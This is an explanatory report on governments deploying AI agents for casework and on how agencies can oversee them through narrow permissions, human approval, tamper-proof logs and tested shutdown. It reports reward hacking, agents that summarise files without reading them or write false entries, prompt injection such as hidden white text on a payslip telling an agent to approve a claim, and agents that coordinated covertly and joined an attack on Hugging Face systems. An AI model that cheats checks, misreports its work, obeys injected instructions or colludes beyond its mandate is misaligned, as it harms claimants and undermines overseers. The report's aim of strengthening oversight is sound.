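In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. It plans to introduce agents in phases, assess their performance and impact as it goes, and train all federal employees to use AI tools.

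During those two years the government will also judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards, which gives them a reason to convert services before testing them properly. "Half of services" could mean routine renewals or decisions about who gets support. The announcement does not specify which decisions agents may make alone or how a person could contest one, though those details may come later. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, has since reviewed the project, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*.

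At the meeting that launched the plan, the cabinet also approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between public bodies. This would spare people repeated form-filling and make an agent much more useful. But a wrong entry like Marsh's could also spread to more public bodies, so the UAE will need a reliable way to correct shared records.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) is a statement of 25 September by officials from several countries, brought together under the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They write that agents could bring real value, but that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe and trustworthy. The officials wrote in their own names, and the statement is not official OECD policy. They have set out to learn what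 governing with agents should look like in practice, which suggests that their governments do not yet know.

Some governments already run such services. In Abu Dhabi, TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire. In Ukraine, people can ask Diia.AI for an income certificate in a chat window and receive it in their government account. Singapore has tested an agent that guided applicants through a mock application for social assistance. These are sensible places to start, because a wrongly renewed card is fairly easy to cancel, a certificate only repeats what the records contain, and a mock application affects no real claims.

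These services show that agents can complete simple transactions for the public, but Biometric Update's account of them includes no error rates, savings or complaint figures. Governments' measurement of AI in general is often weak. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that only ten of 36 countries surveyed had any study of the impact of an AI use, although half said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings. Fourteen required a risk assessment before deployment, 11 audited systems afterwards, and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, before most governments had agents to assess, and does not include Germany or the United States.

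### What people could gain

The case for agents is strongest where people lose out because dealing with the government is hard work. Someone who is ill may miss a renewal date, and Abu Dhabi's service removes that risk for disability card holders. An agent that can search several databases could also spare a claimant from giving the same facts to several offices. In Doyle's case, a better agent might have noticed that Marsh had already registered for electricity elsewhere, asked Doyle one question by text message and finished the job the same afternoon.

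Public administration also suits automation in some respects, because many tasks are well documented, similarly structured and frequent. Less autonomous systems have already saved a lot of paperwork. The OECD reports that a Korean system for drafting procurement documents cut preparation time by 70%, and that Iceland's chatbot handles 90% of the messages citizens send through the central government portal. Neither system decides what anyone is entitled to, so these figures are evidence that automation is fast but don't show that it would make sound decisions.

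Easier access would bring agencies more work. People can use their own AI agents to find benefits, fill in forms and lodge objections, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the extra demand could overload agencies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) is about this problem. Some of the increase would be good, since it would come from people who were always entitled to help. But an agency that budgets for fewer staff because its agent is fast may need more people to hear appeals.

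### What German officials told researchers

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies are set up to supervise agents. They reviewed the research literature and interviewed six German officials in AI-related roles, each from a different agency: three federal, two state and one municipal.

Based on the literature, an agency needs to be able to divide responsibility for an AI agent among the departments involved, see what the agent is doing, test it before use, protect it against attack and have someone independent audit it.

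The interviews suggested that agencies would find this hard. Oversight was well established only where the law required it, and just one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at set moments, such as when a project started or used a new kind of data, and oversight generally stopped once a unit had given its approval.

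Relations between the two sides were often adversarial. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", cutting back a project before the compliance units saw it. Staff outside the digital units tended to have few digital skills and heavy workloads, and they saw supervising imperfect software as one more burden. Officials who had worked in mixed teams, where compliance experts helped run the project, reported better results.

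Checks at set moments are much less useful when an agent handles the case. Doyle's agent combined the population register with tax data, a use of personal data that the data protection unit might have wanted to examine, but the unit could not examine thousands of such combinations a week. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend moving day-to-day oversight into the departments whose work the agent does, with central coordination and some central oversight. They also want departments to cooperate more closely, since an agent's actions cross departmental boundaries.

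They advise people who build monitoring tools to make separate ones for technical experts and caseworkers, and to involve caseworkers in designing theirs, because a benefits officer can judge an action such as "added a second adult to the household" much more easily than a performance metric. The tools should also allow for gaps in the log left by old computer systems and paper files, and should hand a case to a person when automated monitoring is not enough.

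Six interviews are a small basis for these conclusions. The researchers found their interviewees through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so these officials were probably more interested in the subject than most. They described how their agencies oversee digital projects in general, and the researchers plausibly inferred that agents will make the problems worse. A harder problem is that the plan requires caseworkers who already feel overloaded to do more supervision. An agency would have to take other work away from them, which uses up some of the time it hoped to save.

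### How reliable are agents at casework?

Research on agents in public administration has barely begun. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on government AI from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agent. Their sample favoured highly cited papers, so it would have missed some recent work. Since then, a few studies have examined how to test agents for public bodies, and commercial testers have published figures on how agents behave in general.

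Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

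In casework, the equivalent might be an agent that has to confirm a claimant's identity before closing a file and ticks the box without checking. Suppose an agency's agent handles 50,000 cases a year and could take such a shortcut in one case in 20, or 2,500 cases. It would make 20 false entries at the lowest rate in the test, about 100 at 4.1%, and 1,570 at the highest rate. The choice of model could therefore matter more than almost anything else in the contract.

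The real figures could be very different, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to show whether a model cheats, and nobody has measured how often ordinary casework gives an agent the chance. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company argues that agents get such chances many times a day, so even a low rate of cheating adds up. A low score for cheating is also weak evidence of legal accuracy, since an agent can follow a bad plan without cheating, as Doyle's did.

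The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A claimant could put white text on a scanned payslip telling the agent to approve the claim, or a hostile former partner could send a document telling it to report a change of household. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 94.3% against the least resistant. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds that a model's results can differ greatly from one kind of test to another, so an agency can't rely on a single good score. Anyone can send documents to a benefits office, so prompt injection matters more there than in an office that handles only its own files.

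General tests of agents are a poor guide to how well they would handle public work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched more than 1,300 papers for tests that used realistic public-sector tasks, linked those tasks into a process as real casework does, and reported both cost and fairness. No test met all these criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness, and only eight tests covered a linked process specific to the public sector. A language model did most of the sorting, and its judgments about which tests covered a linked process agreed poorly with those of human experts. But it counted more tests than the experts did, so the real number is probably no higher than eight.

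The links between tasks matter because an agent can do each step well and still get the case wrong. Doyle's agent read the register accurately, looked up the right income and addressed the letter as the mailing system required.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) came closer to real public work. It tested ten models as agents on four sets of files, built to imitate a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. The instructions varied in how vague they were. Each set of files contained problems that an attentive employee would notice, such as a review awaiting a decision or figures that didn't match.

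With open instructions such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to summarise the files, they produced something in 86% of runs, but in half of the runs they never opened the records. A caseworker who received one of those summaries might not have known that the agent hadn't read the records.

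Most of the models were small or more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to what an agency would buy today. The researchers also tried the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", as a busy manager might put it. Most models still did little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records, which no other model did under that instruction. This result could become more relevant as models improve, because an agent that does more has more opportunities to put something false on file.

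The files in these tests never changed and nobody answered the agents' messages, so the results don't cover a case like Doyle's, where a letter went astray. But an agency can use the same method to build a test from its own records before it signs a contract. The test could include a former tenant in the register, a letter that gets no reply and a payslip with hidden instructions. Kozachek and Srivastava leave it to the agency to decide which results count as failures, and it should decide before it sees the results.

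### Limiting what an agent can do

The simplest protection for Doyle would have been to give the agent fewer permissions. The agent needed only to change an address. Without the power to alter a household or suspend an allowance, it would have had to pass the question about Marsh to a person. Software outside the agent should enforce such limits, because the agent may misread a written instruction not to suspend payments, or an attacker may override it.

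Marie Eichholtzer, another World Bank specialist, recommended at the November webinar that every agent have its own identity and time-limited credentials. Eichholtzer was mainly discussing agents that act for citizens, which should never use a citizen's login, but the same reasoning applies inside an agency. If an agent works through a caseworker's account, the log will show that the caseworker suspended the allowance, even though the agent did.

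Eichholtzer also rated how well existing digital systems perform the checks a service should make before it lets an agent act. They do well at confirming the identity of the person who approves an action, but the ability to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built". An agency that wants narrow permissions therefore can't assume its identity system will enforce them.

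Those permissions should follow from a delegation set out in law. The World Bank's proposal for agents that represent people is a good model. Under it, each grant of authority would record who gave it, on whose behalf, which acts it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent may pass it on. A regulation could apply this to the agency's own agent. It might allow the agent to update addresses and request documents, forbid it to reduce or suspend a payment, and name the official accountable for its work. It should also cover passing tasks to other agents. Otherwise, an agent without the power to suspend Doyle's allowance might pass the task to one that has it.

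Legislatures have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes how American law lets Congress create expert agencies and then sharply limits what they may do. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because Congress can summon the head of an agency to explain a decision. When an AI agent decides a case, the named official has to explain the decision, and can do so only with a good record of what happened.

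### Approval before harm that is hard to undo

An official should approve an action before the agent takes it if a mistake would affect the person in ways that are hard to undo. Reversing a suspension takes a few seconds in the database, but by then Doyle may have missed the rent and received an eviction notice.

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 changes of address a year, with six actions in each. Approving all 120,000 actions at one minute each would take 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year. If the agent proposes a suspension in 2% of cases, an official could instead spend half an hour on each of those 400 cases, or 200 hours in total. Half an hour is long enough to open the register, notice when Marsh's entry was last updated and telephone Doyle. The official would still need the power and independence to refuse, as any human reviewer does. The payment should continue until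 someone approves the suspension.

A rule about suspensions would miss harm that builds up from small steps. Adding Marsh to the household looked harmless, and the rule would not have stopped the tax office from acting on that change. The agency could let the agent propose changes to shared records but hold them until Doyle has had a chance to object. This would delay some correct updates by a week or two, which seems acceptable for facts about who lives with whom.

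### Logs and a switch that works

Besides what any complete log contains, an agent's log should include the instructions it received, every database it searched, every entry it changed and the messages it sent. Each entry that the agent inferred should be labelled as inferred in the shared record itself, so that the tax office can see that nobody has confirmed that Marsh lives in the household. The log should also list which other bodies received the entry, so that after Doyle's appeal the agency could remove Marsh from the household and tell the city to restore the discount.

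The agent should not be able to alter its own log. Eichholtzer's principle is that an AI system should never police itself and that systems outside it should check every action it takes. Another AI system might read much of the log, subject to the limits that apply to any automated auditor.

An agency that runs hundreds of AI agents should monitor what they do together, because watching them one at a time may not be enough. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, which are very different from government tasks such as processing changes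 of address, but the incident shows that agents can cooperate in ways their operators did not plan.

The agency should also be able to stop its agents. Stopping an agent is more complicated than switching off a calculator, because the agent may have letters awaiting replies, queued tasks and suspensions due to take effect next week. If the agency had stopped Doyle's agent after it sent the letter, the deadline could still have passed and another program might have suspended the allowance. To shut down an agent properly, the agency has to cancel the agent's credentials and scheduled actions, keep payments going and give staff a list of unfinished cases.

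The agency can only find out whether stopping the agent works by testing it. It could stop the agent on an ordinary working day, time how long the agent keeps changing records, and see whether staff can pick up the unfinished cases. The official with the authority to order a stop should run the test.

### Staff who can still do the work

Shutting down an AI agent helps very little if the agency can't run the service by hand. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 claims a year and an experienced caseworker needs half an hour for each. Deciding them all takes 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff. If the agency has kept only five and has to stop its agent for four weeks, about 3,850 claims arrive and the staff decide about 1,280, leaving about 2,570 households waiting. Knowing this, the head of the agency may keep a faulty agent running.

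That pressure makes the loss of staff a risk even if the agent makes no mistakes. This risk can build up before an agency has any agents. In February 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. It did not give AI agents as the reason, but an agency that has lost an eighth of its staff has fewer people to take over if it later has to stop using an agent. Hiring in a hurry may not make up for the loss, as Robodebt's temporary workers showed.

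The loss of skill that Bainbridge described could affect caseworkers too. Someone who has spent five years approving an agent's proposals may never have decided a claim from the beginning. The UAE promises to train its employees to master AI tools. Mastering them is useful for supervising agents, but it is a different skill from working out who lives in a flat when the register is wrong.

An agency could preserve its staff's skill at deciding cases by having them decide a random sample from start to finish without seeing the agent's work. If each of the 15 caseworkers it once needed spent a tenth of their time on this, they would decide about 5,000 claims a year. The agency could also compare their decisions with the agent's and review the disagreements to see whether staff or the agent was right more often. This would measure the agent's reliability better than any general test.

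The World Bank recommends keeping a non-digital way to reach public services for people who can't or don't want to use an agent. Staff who run that route every day will be used to handling cases without the agent when the agency has to switch it off. Doyle could also use that route to bring the tenancy agreement to staff.
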